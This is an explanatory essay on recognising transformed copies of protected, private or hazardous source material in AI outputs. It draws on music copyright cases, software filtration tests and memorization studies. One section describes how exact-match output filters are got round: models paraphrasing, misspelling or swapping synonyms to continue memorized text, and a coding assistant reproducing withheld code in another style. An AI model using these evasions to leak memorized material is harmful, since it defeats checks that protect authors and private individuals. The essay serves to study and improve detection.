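# Detecting when AI outputs are transformed versions of protected or hazardous source material

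## What counts as a transformed copy

A transformed copy is a work or piece of text that derives from an earlier one but no longer matches it exactly. Paraphrasing a text, translating it, moving a melody into another key, and re-recording a song with new musicians all produce transformed copies. American courts have argued over how to recognize them in music since at least the 1940s, and the same problem now arises with generative AI. Language models learn from very large collections of text and sometimes reproduce parts of it, such as a page of a novel, a stranger's phone number, or instructions that the developer doesn't want to release. One common safeguard is an exact-match filter, which checks each output against a store of known material and blocks it if a long enough run of words is the same, but altered copies can get past it.

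Call the earlier material the source. Derivation is the causal fact that an output came from the source and did not arise independently.

### One sentence in four versions

Take as the source a sentence from an invented story:

> The ferryman kept a brass key under the third plank of the jetty, and every winter, when the river froze, he moved it to the hollow of the old pear tree behind his sister's house.

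Imagine a filter that blocks any output sharing ten consecutive words with it. If a model writes the sentence out unchanged, all thirty-five words match and the filter stops it. Now change four words:

> The ferryman kept a brass key beneath the third plank of the jetty, and each winter, when the river froze, he shifted it to the hollow of the ancient pear tree behind his sister's house.

The longest run in common is down to seven words ("the third plank of the jetty, and"), so the sentence passes, though few readers would call it new. The operator could tighten the limit to seven words, at the price of blocking more stock phrases that belong to nobody. A paraphrase escapes even that:

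> A boatman hid a brass key under the third board of his landing stage. Each year, when the water froze over, he carried it up to his sister's garden and tucked it inside a hollow pear tree.

Nothing longer than a pair of words survives, and a filter that blocked every shared pair would block most English prose. The last version drops the story and keeps the facts:

> Key: jetty, third plank. Winter: pear tree, sister's house.

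The filter finds nothing to flag here either. Whether this is a problem depends on the source. If it was a short story, these nine words take almost nothing its author would miss. If it was a private letter and the key opens a real front door, they reveal everything sensitive in the letter, and a reader learns it faster than by reading the original.

### Two questions and three kinds of source

The example combines two questions that are better kept separate: whether the output derived from the source, and whether it carries what made the source worth protecting. The answer to one can be yes when the answer to the other is no. A model trained on the ferryman story might write that rivers freeze in winter, which isn't worth protecting even if the model learned it from the story. A model that had never seen the letter might still guess that the key is under a plank, based on what people with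 jetties generally do. An exact-match filter measures overlap, which is a decent proxy for both answers when copying is word for word but a poor one when the text has been transformed.

How much each question matters depends on the kind of source. Copyright protects expression, the particular way an author put something. The Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, excludes ideas, procedures, processes and facts from protection, and gives the names and addresses in a telephone directory as an example of unprotected facts.

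With private information, the facts themselves need protecting. A name joined to a home address is a leak in any wording and any language. E-mail addresses are a partial exception. Exact matching suits them fairly well because one wrong letter makes them useless. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) reports at most seventeen verbatim matches in any one language for a small multilingual model. Hazardous knowledge, such as a method for causing mass harm, is usually a procedure, and a paraphrased procedure works as well as the original, sometimes better if the paraphrase is clearer.

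So the things copyright leaves free for everyone are nearly the same things that must not leak from the other two kinds of source. This affects the choice of method, because copyright experts often remove facts and common elements before comparing two works, a step known as filtration. Filtering the letter about the key would remove the secret before the comparison.

Whether the output was derived from the source also matters more for some kinds of material than others. A songwriter who independently arrives at the same tune has a complete defense to a copyright claim. A dangerous procedure does the same harm whether a model memorized it from one document or worked it out. Private information falls between these cases. A correctly guessed address exposes a person as much as a memorized one, but only the memorized one shows that the developer trained on the record.

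### What a music plaintiff has to prove

Courts have had the most practice with disguised copies in music, where a song on the radio is two works. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings* distinguishes the musical composition, which is the music and any words, from the sound recording, which is the series of sounds that a performer or producer fixed. In an example from another Copyright Office circular, a recording of Aretha Franklin singing "Rolling in the Deep" is a separate work from the song itself, which Adele and Paul Epworth wrote.

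Separate rights protect a song's composition and its recording. The University of Oregon's *Sound Recordings* explains that the recording right does not cover an imitation, however close, if the imitator makes the sounds afresh. A band that replays a famous track note for note has therefore copied the composition but not the recording. An exact comparison of the two audio files would find no match, even though the new file contains the whole song.

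Forensic musicologists sort out such cases by comparing musical works for courts, publishers or advertisers. McBrearty (2023), in *What does a forensic musicologist do?*, describes a practice that serves plaintiffs, defendants, and clients who want a track checked before release. Those clients can respond to a worrying resemblance by changing the notes. The musicologist transcribes both works, lines them up, and searches the prior art, the earlier music that may already contain whatever they share. According to Musicologize's *Music Expert Witness Services*, the expert describes the musical facts, and the court or jury decides whether they amount to infringement.

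Besides ownership of a valid copyright, a US plaintiff must prove two things, which the Ninth Circuit's *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020) calls "copying" and "unlawful appropriation". These correspond closely to the two questions above. Copying concerns whether the later work was derived from the earlier one. Defendants rarely admit to it, so plaintiffs usually rely on circumstantial evidence that the defendant had access to the earlier work and that the two works share similarities that point to copying. Without evidence of access, a "striking similarity" can be enough, according to the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *17.17 Copying—Access and Substantial Similarity*. Unlawful appropriation means that the two works are substantially similar in their protected expression.

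*Skidmore* shows that a plaintiff can prove access and still lose on similarity. The dispute was over the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" and an earlier instrumental, "Taurus". The jury found that Jimmy Page and Robert Plant had access to "Taurus" before they created their song. The plaintiff lost because the jury also found that the original elements of "Taurus" were not objectively similar to "Stairway to Heaven". The distinction between composition and recording also hurt the plaintiff's case. The copyright covered only the sheet music deposited with the Copyright Office, so the trial judge did not let the jury use the recorded performance, which had extra embellishments, in its comparison.

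McBrearty objects that the two steps are circular in practice. Without a confession or a paper trail, the best evidence of copying is the similarity itself, and the strength of that evidence depends on how original the shared notes are, which is a question for the second step. This seems right as an account of how experts work, but the steps still have different requirements. The Ninth Circuit lets unprotected elements count as evidence of copying but not toward appropriation. The third plank in the ferryman sentence is one such element. It is a bare fact, which no author owns, but it is so arbitrary that a second text with a brass key under the third plank of a jetty very probably came from the first.

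Lawsuits over AI outputs now follow the same two steps. In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss authors' claims that ChatGPT's outputs infringed their books. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that he relied on two outputs about novels by George R.R. Martin. Stein considered copying first. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), notes that it was enough at that stage of the case for the authors to allege that OpenAI had access to the books and that the outputs drew on them.

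Stein wrote that a ChatGPT summary conveyed the feel of the original "by parroting the plot, characters, and themes", according to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025). This is non-literal copying, the reuse of plot, structure, melody or ideas with little or no exact overlap. Stein had earlier held that summaries of news articles were not substantially similar to the articles. A summary can therefore retain protected material from a novel but very little from a news report. The ruling let the case proceed but did not find infringement.

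### Memorization, extraction and error rates

An allegation of copying gets a complaint past a motion to dismiss, but showing that a particular output came from a particular source takes evidence about the model. People often confuse two terms for that evidence, memorization and extraction. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, uses memorization to mean that the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold a piece of the training data in some form, and extraction to mean that the model reproduces the memorized text in its output. A model can memorize text that no known prompt extracts.

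Researchers mostly infer memorization from extraction. They usually require a match of at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 37 words, because shorter matches may be coincidence. The ferryman sentence has 35 words, so by that standard it would be slightly too short to show memorization even if a model reproduced it exactly.

Every test for copies misses some copies and flags some outputs that aren't copies. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are transformed copies and 900 arose independently.

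| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed copy | 80 | 20 |
| Independent output | 45 | 855 |

The true positive rate is the share of real copies that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Even at that rate, 45 of the 125 flags are wrong, more than a third, and the share of wrong flags grows as copies get rarer. With 100 copies among 100,000 outputs, the same detector would raise 5,075 flags, and only 80 of them would be correct. Memorization research has the same problem with short matches. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 24% of apparent ten-token extractions from one open model were false positives.

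### A perfect filter and what came through

In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) tested the exact-match approach at its best, using a filter that ran while the model was writing. Before each new token, the filter checked whether that token would complete a ten-token run from the training data. If so, the model had to choose another token. The check used a Bloom filter, a compact lookup structure that sometimes raises a false alarm but never misses an item on its list. The list held only runs that occurred ten or more times in the training data, so the filter could miss rarer ones.

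The team gave GPT-Neo, a family of open models, the first 50 tokens of passages from the training data and had them write the next 50. With the filter on, continuations were less similar to the originals, especially for passages that the training data repeated often, but near-copies still appeared. When the filter blocked the exact next token, a model could misspell a word, change the punctuation or spacing, or use a synonym, and then continue with the memorized text. Changing about one token in ten is enough to pass such a filter, and it leaves the rest of the passage intact. In 0.16% of samples, the filtered text was noticeably closer to the original than the unfiltered text was.

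Ippolito's team also tested GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant with its own optional filter. Copilot withheld a well-known piece of public code when the prompt closely followed the original, but when the prompt used a different surface style, Copilot produced the same code in that style.

Ippolito and colleagues then repeated an earlier study's measurements, counting near-copies along with exact ones, and found up to twice as much memorization. That result depends on the cutoff for a near-copy. They counted a continuation as one if it scored above 0.75 on BLEU, which measures, from 0 to 1, how many short word sequences two texts share. They chose 0.75 by looking at examples, and warned that it could both overcount and undercount near-copies and that human judges might not agree with every case. They still thought exact matching was useful for finding obvious memorization.

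The experiment also measured only whether outputs were derived from a source, since it treated reciting a private phone number the same as reciting a presidential speech. According to *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), research has since moved further away from string matching, which leaves open what to use instead.

### Five views on recognizing a copy

Many forensic musicologists would break both works into their elements, set aside those that are common property, and compare the distinctive ones that remain. Others ask whether an ordinary reader or listener finds the two works alike overall. Some want proof of how the source led to the output, which means evidence that a songwriter had access to the source or that a model memorized it. Supporters of watermarks and provenance records would rather mark material in advance, with a hidden signal or a signed history of the file,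 so that later checks don't depend on judging resemblance. Still others ignore origin and judge an output only by what it reveals, so they would call the nine-word note about the key a leak however its writer learned the information.

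## Taking works apart and comparing what is distinctive

Forensic musicologists who work by analysis compare the melody, harmony and rhythm of two songs separately, because they distrust even their own impression that the songs sound alike. Two dance tracks with the same tempo and synthesizer will sound related even if neither songwriter ever heard the other's work, and listeners can miss a copied tune when a different band plays it in a different key.

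Forensic musicologists' main argument for taking works apart is that other people can check the result. Begault, Heise and Peltier call for a "consistent, replicable, and objectively verifiable approach" in *Forensic Musicology*. If a witness testifies that two melodies both drop from the third note of the scale to the second on a strong beat, the other side can look at the notes and point out any error, which it can't do if she says only that the songs feel alike. McBrearty's rule of thumb at Musicologize is that an expert report "should read like something a second analyst could replicate".

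Analysis can also find that two works are less alike than they sound. Ehrenberg's *Forensic analysis finds 'Blurred Lines' case not so clear* describes how the musicologist Joe Bennett analyzed "Blurred Lines" just after a jury found that it infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". Bennett compared the two basslines and found different notes, rhythms and phrasing, and even different scales. He says an analyst must be objective enough to ignore whether music is good or bad and ask "simply whether it's the same or different".

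### Transcription and undoing a disguise

The procedure starts with transcription. McBrearty transcribes both works himself and finishes his own comparison before he reads what the client or the other side believes. Mistakes in transcription carry through the rest of the analysis. A misheard pitch changes an interval, and simplifying a rhythm can make two different figures appear to match. Begault and colleagues also recommend that the expert write down in advance which features to compare and what will count as a match for each. Otherwise the expert can easily hear both songs first and then pick whichever features happen to agree.

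Next, the expert puts both works in the same key by replacing note names with scale degrees, which number each note by its position in the scale. C-D-E in C major and F-G-A in F major both become 1-2-3, so moving a tune up to suit a singer's voice doesn't affect the comparison. Measuring note lengths in beats instead of seconds removes differences in tempo. Changes of instrument don't affect the comparison either, because a written melody looks the same whether a trumpet or a voice performs it.

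Ornament is harder to undo, since pop singers slide between notes and add decorations that nobody wrote down. The expert has to judge which notes are structural and reduce each performance to its underlying melody. Begault and colleagues give the example of the 1976 case over George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" and the Chiffons' "He's So Fine". The plaintiff's expert stripped away the performance style and found the same two short figures in both songs. Neither figure was particularly original, but the court thought the pattern of repeating the first several times and then the second was. It concluded that Harrison had copied the song, perhaps subconsciously.

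A decorative note also helped to convince the court. The Chiffons sang it, and Billy Preston performed it in the earliest recording of Harrison's song. A strict reduction would have left out that note, so experts have good reason to keep a record of the ornaments they remove. An ornament may belong to the performance and not the composition, but an unusual one that appears in both songs is evidence that the second came from the first.

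Ordinary editing software can disguise a copied recording by changing its pitch but not its speed, or its speed but not its pitch, and the expert has to undo the change before comparing the recordings. In one case that Begault and colleagues describe, an unaccompanied vocal group believed that a broadcast had used its recording, while the respondent said that new singers had made the broadcast version. The group drifted flat as it sang, but the singers in the broadcast stayed in tune. Pitch-correction software could have produced that difference, so the expert had to try applying such a correction. The small moment-to-moment wobbles in individual singers' voices made pitch correction an unlikely explanation, and the timing and melody also differed.

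An expert who is free to reverse any alteration may find a resemblance even where nothing was copied. In *Johnson v. Gordon* (2005), the plaintiff's expert found a resemblance only after turning a melody upside down and backwards, changing its rhythm and adding a note. Even then, some notes didn't match. Begault and colleagues call this analytic exaggeration, and they pass on a warning that even ordinary reduction can make two songs look more or less alike than they are. A sensible check would be to apply the same reduction to songs that nobody suspects of copying. If they match too, the method is producing the resemblance.

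### Lining up the notes

Once both melodies are rows of numbers, a computer can count the matches. Yuan, Cronin and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases*, used a measure called percent melodic identity. They moved both melodies to the same key, gave every note the same length, aligned the two sequences, and counted the identical notes. If ID is that count and L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the melodies, then:

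> PMI = 100 × ID ÷ ((L₁ + L₂) ÷ 2)

The alignment step matters because a single added note pushes everything after it out of place. Take a source melody 1-2-3-5-3-2-1 and a copy with one extra passing note, 1-2-3-4-5-3-2-1. Compared position by position, only the first three notes agree. Leaving a gap in the source restores the match:

```
Source:  1  2  3  –  5  3  2  1
Copy:    1  2  3  4  5  3  2  1
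```

Now seven notes match. The mean length is 7.5, so the score rises from 40% to 93%. Yuan and colleagues found the best placement of gaps with the Needleman-Wunsch algorithm, which geneticists use to compare molecular sequences. It rewards matches and penalizes mismatches and gaps. For example, if each match adds one point and each mismatch or gap subtracts one, the version with the gap scores 7 − 1 = 6, while the position-by-position version scores 3 − 5 = −2. The algorithm builds the best alignment of the full sequences from the best alignments of their opening segments, so it doesn't have to try every possible alignment.

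Suppose one melody has 20 notes, another has 24, and 11 match after alignment. The mean length is 22, so the score is 11/22, or 50%. The measure agreed with the court's decision in 30 of the 40 cases that Yuan and colleagues studied. But it doesn't account for rhythm, and it gives a match on a common phrase, such as one from a nursery rhyme, the same weight as a match on an unusual one.

### Prior art and filtration

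The musicologist searches the prior art to find out which matches support the plaintiff's claim. A figure that appears in many earlier songs weakens the claim, because the later songwriter could have picked it up from any of them and the plaintiff doesn't own it anyway.

Suppose that 5 of the 11 matching notes belong to a stock figure. Removing them from both melodies leaves 15 and 19 notes, with 6 matches. The mean length is now 17, so the score is 6 ÷ 17, or 35%. This filtration step is added here for illustration and isn't part of the formula that Yuan and colleagues used. Filtration can also raise a score. If the longer melody contained four more stock notes that matched nothing, removing them too would leave 15 notes in each melody and raise the score to 40%.

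Companies now sell tools that estimate whose music influenced an AI-generated track and pay royalties accordingly. McBrearty (2026), in *AI Music Attribution Is Not Copyright Clearance*, objects that the scores don't filter out unprotected elements. A track might score as 4% Billy Joel, or much more, because it shares chords, drum patterns and timbres that anyone may use. He thinks a clean score proves just as little, because the track could still contain a protected melody.

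Finding the shared figure in older songs often nearly settles a dispute, but failing to find it is much weaker evidence. McBrearty points out that nobody can search all of music. If an expert checks 100 songs chosen at random and none contains the figure, it could still occur in about 3% of all songs, because a search of that size would miss a figure that common about one time in twenty. Finding none in 10,000 songs lowers that limit to about 0.03%, which is much better evidence that the figure is rare. Even then, the result holds only for the kind of music in the collection.

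### Why a rare match should count for more

Filtration treats each element as either common or distinctive, but rarity comes in degrees. A simple way to reflect this is to weight each match by log₂(1 ÷ f), where f is the share of earlier songs that contain the matched element. In a collection of 10,000 songs, a figure that appears in 2,000 has f = 0.2 and a weight of about 2.3. A figure that appears in 10 has f = 0.001 and a weight of about 10, so one match on it counts for more than four matches on the common figure.

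Researchers have built similar weighting into software. Yuan and colleagues describe an algorithm by Müllensiefen and Pendzich (2009) that compares the steps between successive notes in two melodies and weights those steps against the same profiles for 14,063 pop songs.

The weights of shared features are logarithms, so adding them amounts to multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if the features are independent. Suppose one song in ten uses a certain chord progression and one in ten uses a certain bassline. If the two were unrelated, one song in a hundred would have both. But basslines tend to follow chords, so the true figure could be close to one in ten. McBrearty compares wrongly assuming independence to the error in *People v. Collins* (1968), a criminal case in which an expert multiplied the probabilities of several traits, making innocence look impossible. The California Supreme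 Court reversed the conviction, partly because nobody had shown that the traits were independent. It is safer to count how many earlier songs contain the whole combination.

### *Swirsky v. Carey*

In *Swirsky v. Carey* (2004), a claim based on short elements that didn't match exactly succeeded on appeal in the Ninth Circuit. Seth Swirsky and Warryn Campbell argued that the chorus of Mariah Carey's "Thank God I Found You" copied the chorus of their "One of Those Love Songs", which the group Xscape had released eighteen months earlier. The lyrics and verse melodies were clearly different.

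Their expert, Robert Walser of UCLA, testified that the two choruses had the same basic shape and emphasized the same pitches, over very similar basslines and chords. He left out the singers' decorations and gave more weight to notes on the beat, which are more prominent to the ear. In the third measure, for example, the melodies used different notes, but both stressed the second degree of the scale over an A in the bass and then settled on the third degree over a D. Walser also reported differences, including a fourth measure that was "dramatically different".

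The trial judge compared the full note sequences measure by measure, found too little in common, and ended the case before trial. The appeals court reversed. The judges reasoned that anyone can see that 2-2-2-2-2-2-1-2-1-3 doesn't match 2-2-4-3-2-3, and that musicologists would be unnecessary if that comparison were enough. The trial judge's method was close to an exact-match filter and had the same weakness, since it could miss similarities between sequences that don't match note for note.

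The trial judge had also concluded that nobody could own the first measure of Swirsky's chorus, because it was closer in pitch to "For He's a Jolly Good Fellow" than to Carey's song. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that a folk tune in a different meter was weak evidence of what is commonplace in R&B and that one earlier song can't make a phrase common. It also refused to rule that seven notes are too few to protect.

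The judges in *Swirsky* decided only that a jury should hear the claim. They did not find that Carey had copied anything. The decision still mattered to later plaintiffs. Courts had often dismissed music cases early because they found the plaintiff's expert legally inadequate, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *9th Circuit's Acceptance of 'Melodic Reduction' May Change Music Infringement Litigation* (2004). The *Swirsky* plaintiffs also had to show less similarity because Carey had conceded, for that stage of the case, that she had a high degree of access to the song. The Ninth Circuit later abandoned the rule that lowered the required similarity in such cases in *Skidmore*.

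### "Dark Horse"

A similar claim failed in the Ninth Circuit's *Gray v. Hudson* (2022). Marcus Gray, a Christian rapper who performs as Flame, and his co-writers sued Katy Perry over an ostinato, a short instrumental figure that repeats throughout a song. They said that the one in her "Dark Horse" copied the one in their "Joyful Noise". Both figures use the minor scale, and both give every note the same length. In scale degrees, they run as follows:

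| | First eight notes | Next eight notes |
|---|---|---|
| "Joyful Noise" | 3-3-3-3-2-2-2-1 | 3-3-3-3-2-2-2-6 |
| "Dark Horse" | 3-3-3-3-2-2-1-5 | 3-3-3-3-2-2-1-5 |

Twelve of the sixteen notes match in place, so percent melodic identity would be at least 75%. The plaintiffs' expert, Todd Decker, listed "five or six points of similarity", including length, rhythm, melodic shape and timbre. He said no single one would have been enough for him and that his opinion rested on the combination. Lawrence Ferrara, for the defense, stressed the different endings. He also showed that "Jolly Old Saint Nicholas" uses the same six opening pitches, 3-3-3-3-2-2, and that "Merrily We Roll Along" has a very similar sequence.

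In the summer of 2019, the jury awarded the plaintiffs about $2.8 million. According to Christian's *Copyright Infringement Analysis in Music*, the trial judge threw out the verdict in March 2020, and the appeals court agreed with her. The judges found nothing on Decker's list that the plaintiffs could own. An even rhythm was too simple to protect. The synthesizer's timbre belonged to the recording, and the plaintiffs had sued only over the composition. The sequence of pitches was too basic when separated from its rhythm, although an eight-note melody with both pitch and rhythm might qualify for protection.

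That left the combination, in which the shared part was 3-3-3-3-2-2 in an even rhythm. The judges described this as two neighboring notes of a descending minor scale, with repetitions, and thought protecting it would come close to giving someone a monopoly on the scale. Removing those six notes from each half leaves four notes in each song, at most one of which matches.

Prior art mattered more here than in *Swirsky*, even though Ferrara's tunes were in a major key and no closer in genre to hip-hop than "Jolly Good Fellow" was to R&B. This is partly because the *Gray* judges had a full trial record. Decker had dismissed the older tunes as unimportant but hadn't disputed that they shared the pattern, and he had conceded that several of his elements were commonplace. There was also less shared material. Walser had pointed to the combination of melody, bass and chords through most of a chorus,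 while Decker pointed to an eight-note figure.

The court never decided whether Perry's producers had taken the figure from "Joyful Noise". The jury had found that the producers had a reasonable opportunity to hear the song, and the judges saw no need to review that finding. So "Dark Horse" may or may not be a transformed copy. The case established only that anyone may use what the two songs share.

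### Can dissection dissolve any work?

One objection to *Gray* is that an expert can break any work into parts too small to protect, since nobody owns the notes in a melody or the words in a novel. In a law review note on *Swirsky*, Rosenberg goes further and argues that nobody can properly analyze music's objective components apart from its subjective ones.

Copyright lawyers usually reply that a combination of common elements can be original even if none of its parts is, an argument they call selection and arrangement. The *Swirsky* judges relied on it when they wrote that pulling elements out of a song without also looking at them together gives "an incomplete and distorted musicological analysis". They cited an earlier verdict against the singer Michael Bolton, which the court had upheld based on five elements that nobody could own separately, including a title phrase and a fade-out ending.

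The reply works, but it creates the opposite danger, because almost any two pop songs share some list of ordinary features. McBrearty complains that experts often use a standard so low that any two songs would meet it. He quotes the Supreme Court's remark that "100 uncopyrightable facts do not magically change their status" when someone gathers them in one place. Courts limit this danger by requiring the combination itself to be original, and by giving many such combinations only "thin" protection, against nearly identical copies. The trial judge in *Gray* held that even if the figure in "Joyful Noise" qualified for protection, "Dark Horse" wasn't close enough to infringe it.

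The important question is therefore how unusual the whole combination is, and experts could measure that. The *Gray* judges said that a composer has few choices when writing an eight-note repeating figure. Seven scale degrees in eight positions allow 5,764,801 sequences, so if the choices are few, musical convention must rule most of them out. A search of a large music collection could show how far convention narrows the choice. Outside parties told the trial court that they had found many similar tunes in musical databases, but nobody put that material before the appeals court. Given the tunes Ferrara found, the court's conclusion that the pattern is commonplace seems right, but the court reached it without counting how often the pattern occurs.

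### Software with no copied code left

Judges have had to do the same kind of filtering with computer programs. In the Second Circuit's *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a programmer, Claude Arney, had left Computer Associates for its rival Altai and taken source code with him. He used the code in a new Altai program, OSCAR 3.4, and about 30% of that program was copied. When Computer Associates sued, Altai's president locked the stolen code away and had eight other programmers rewrite the affected parts from a description of what those parts had to do. The new version, OSCAR 3.5, contained none of the stolen code.

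Altai accepted liability for the first version. Computer Associates argued that the second still copied its program's structure, such as the way the modules fitted together. The judges agreed that copyright can cover structure, and repeated an old warning that otherwise "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". They set out a test with three steps:

1. **Abstraction.** Describe the program at several levels, from individual lines of code through the organization of its modules up to its general purpose.
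2. **Filtration.** At each level, remove ideas and anything that efficiency or outside requirements dictate, such as compatibility with other software or standard industry practice. Remove whatever comes from the public domain as well.
3. **Comparison.** Compare what is left with the other program.

The court upheld the ruling that OSCAR 3.5 did not infringe. Abstraction is the most important step for transformed copies because the examiner uses it to decide where to look. The lowest level of the ferryman sentence is its exact words. The next level is a man who moves a brass key from a jetty to a pear tree whenever the river freezes, and the top level is the idea of someone hiding a key. A paraphrase matches nothing at the lowest level but almost everything at the next. A match at the top means very little, since many stories contain a hidden key.

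Filtration is meant for deciding whether copying was unlawful, and doing it too early can remove evidence that copying took place. In *Gates Rubber v. Bando*, reproduced by Digital Law Online, a later appeals court told the trial judge to determine first whether there was copying and then to use the three-step test to decide whether it infringed. In that order, the ferryman's third plank can still serve as evidence of copying.

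### Scoring text against what a model would write anyway

The language-model counterpart of a stock musical figure is a phrase that a model would produce anyway. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) offer a way to exclude such phrases. They split a passage from the training data into a prefix p and the suffix s that follows it. The usual test for memorization is whether P(s | p), the probability that the model continues p with s, is high. But a model might complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" just because that name is a common placeholder.

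The new test therefore adds a second condition. The passage counts as memorized only if P(s | p) is above one threshold and the ratio P(s | p) ÷ P(s) is above another. P(s) is the average probability that the model writes s after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. Tiwari and colleagues estimated it using 5,000 random prefixes for each model.

Suppose a model completes the right prompt with a certain phrase 30% of the time. If it writes the same phrase after 10% of random prompts, the ratio is 3, and the prompt had little effect. If it writes the phrase after one random prompt in 10,000, the ratio is 3,000. In logarithms, the score is log P(s | p) − log P(s). Like the rarity weight for songs, subtracting log P(s) gives a phrase more weight the less often it appears elsewhere.

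In real training text, "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" scored 3.0, while "misguided members of the Autonomie Club" scored 3,358. Across the largest LLaMA and OPT models in the study, which are older open models, 55% to 90% of the sequences that counted as memorized under the usual test failed the new one. The share was highest for short names. Even in a set of passages that each occurred only once in the training data, about 40% were statistically common.

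Those percentages depend on the second threshold. Tiwari and colleagues set it for each model from the average ratio on phrases known to be easy to predict, and they say that this doesn't guarantee a fixed false positive rate. They checked their scores against a method that takes more computation, which involves retraining a model without the passage and testing whether the model can still produce it. On 50 passages, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.71, which is high enough to rank passages by suspicion but too low to settle a dispute over a single passage. They also haven't adapted their own method to models that developers have trained further to follow instructions, which include most chatbots.

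The metric's bigger limitation for transformed copies is that it scores one exact string. It can show that a verbatim match is trivial, as a prior art search does for a tune, but it has no equivalent of melodic reduction. If a model paraphrases the ferryman sentence, someone first has to work out which source passage to compare it with and at what level of abstraction.

Comparison with random prefixes can make an ordinary continuation look distinctive. A prompt about the rivers of Michigan makes the name of a Michigan bay more likely than a prompt about cooking or football does, whether or not the model memorized the passage. Other prompts about Michigan's rivers would make a fairer baseline, just as other R&B songs would have been a better test of the chorus in *Swirsky* than a folk tune.

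## Judging by overall impression

Someone who knows which features an expert will compare can change every one of them and still keep the effect of the original. The ferryman sentence might come out like this:

> The lighthouse keeper kept a silver whistle behind the fourth step of the tower, and every summer, when the visitors came, she moved it to the empty beehive beside her brother's barn.

The character, the object, the hiding places, the season and the relative have all changed, so an expert who compares those details one at a time will find no match. A reader who has just seen the original will still recognize it in the new sentence, which has the same structure and the same mildly secretive tone. People who judge by overall impression would start from that recognition.

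A less concrete list could have captured the resemblance, since "hides a small object and moves it to a relative's place when the season changes" describes both sentences. But the analyst has to notice the resemblance before knowing which general description to write down. A harder problem is that the two sentences may share only an idea, which anyone may use. Readers can recognize the original sentence in the new one without knowing whether they are responding to an idea or to protected expression.

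Supporters also argue that audiences experience a work as a whole. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios, says in its *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026) that "actual people do not experience works of art as protectable elements". If an imitator wins an audience by giving people what they liked in the original, their reaction is good evidence of how much the imitator took.

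### The lay listener in *Arnstein v. Porter*

The Second Circuit gave that audience a formal role in *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946). Ira Arnstein, a songwriter, accused Cole Porter of taking several hits from his work, including "Night and Day" and "Don't Fence Me In". In a commentary published with the opinion, Cronin finds that the two men's songs share only occasional short figures, such as four matching notes at the start of a phrase. The trial judge called Arnstein's story "fantastic" and ended the case early. The Second Circuit reversed and sent the case to a jury, which found for Porter.

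Judge Jerome Frank's opinion separated copying from unlawful appropriation, the two steps that US courts still use. Experts could dissect the songs to help decide whether Porter had copied, but Frank thought their analysis was irrelevant to whether Porter had taken too much. He reasoned that the law protects a songwriter's income, which comes from pleasing the public, rather than their standing among musicians. The jury therefore had to decide whether Porter took "so much of what is pleasing to the ears of lay listeners" that he had taken something that belonged to Arnstein.

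Judge Clark dissented. According to Cronin, Clark thought Frank had it backward, because experts are most useful for telling a court which parts of a song copyright protects. Judges still disagree about this eighty years later.

The ordinary observer test predates Frank. *Nimmer on Copyright* quotes an older version, in which a person who has recently read a story and then watches the film should notice any piracy. According to the treatise, lower courts alone developed the test, and the Supreme Court has neither approved nor rejected it.

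### *Krofft* and the cummerbund

The Ninth Circuit developed its own version in *Sid & Marty Krofft Television Productions, Inc. v. McDonald's Corporation* (Carter, 1977). In 1970, an advertising agency approached the Krofft brothers about a McDonald's campaign using the characters from their children's television show *H. R. Pufnstuf*. The agency later told them that the campaign had been cancelled, but it went ahead, hired former Krofft employees to build the costumes and sets, and used the show's voice artist.

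McDonald's and the agency admitted copying the idea of a fantasyland full of odd characters. They denied copying its expression and listed differences to prove it. Pufnstuf wore a yellow and green dragon suit with a cummerbund, while Mayor McCheese wore pink tails and a diplomat's sash. Carter doubted that an ordinary person, "let alone a child", would even notice the cummerbund. Licensees also seem to have treated the characters as interchangeable despite the different costumes. After the commercials appeared, the Kroffts could no longer sell new licenses, and the Ice Capades, a touring ice show, replaced its Pufnstuf characters with the McDonaldland ones.

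Carter set out two tests. The extrinsic test compared the ideas behind the two works by specific criteria, such as subject matter and setting, and allowed expert testimony. The intrinsic test asked whether an ordinary reasonable person would find the expression of those ideas similar, and it allowed neither expert testimony nor part-by-part analysis of the works. McDonald's lost on the intrinsic test because its commercials had captured the "total concept and feel" of the show.

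The phrase "total concept and feel" came from *Roth Greeting Cards v. United Card* (1970). The text on Roth's cards was too common to protect, but the defendant had copied the way Roth combined words, lettering and artwork. In his concurrence in the Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), Judge Johnstone argues that the phrase originally referred only to this kind of combination. If he is right, the phrase began as another name for selection and arrangement, which an expert can describe and a judge can check.

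Johnstone describes how judges then kept adding items to the extrinsic test until it covered theme, mood and nearly everything else anyone could list. In *Shaw v. Lindheim* (1990), the Ninth Circuit recognized this and redefined both tests. The extrinsic test became an objective comparison of expression, after filtration, and the intrinsic test became whatever subjective judgment was left over. The *Shaw* judges described the intrinsic test as "virtually devoid of analysis", but a plaintiff still has to pass both tests.

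### The "Blurred Lines" trial

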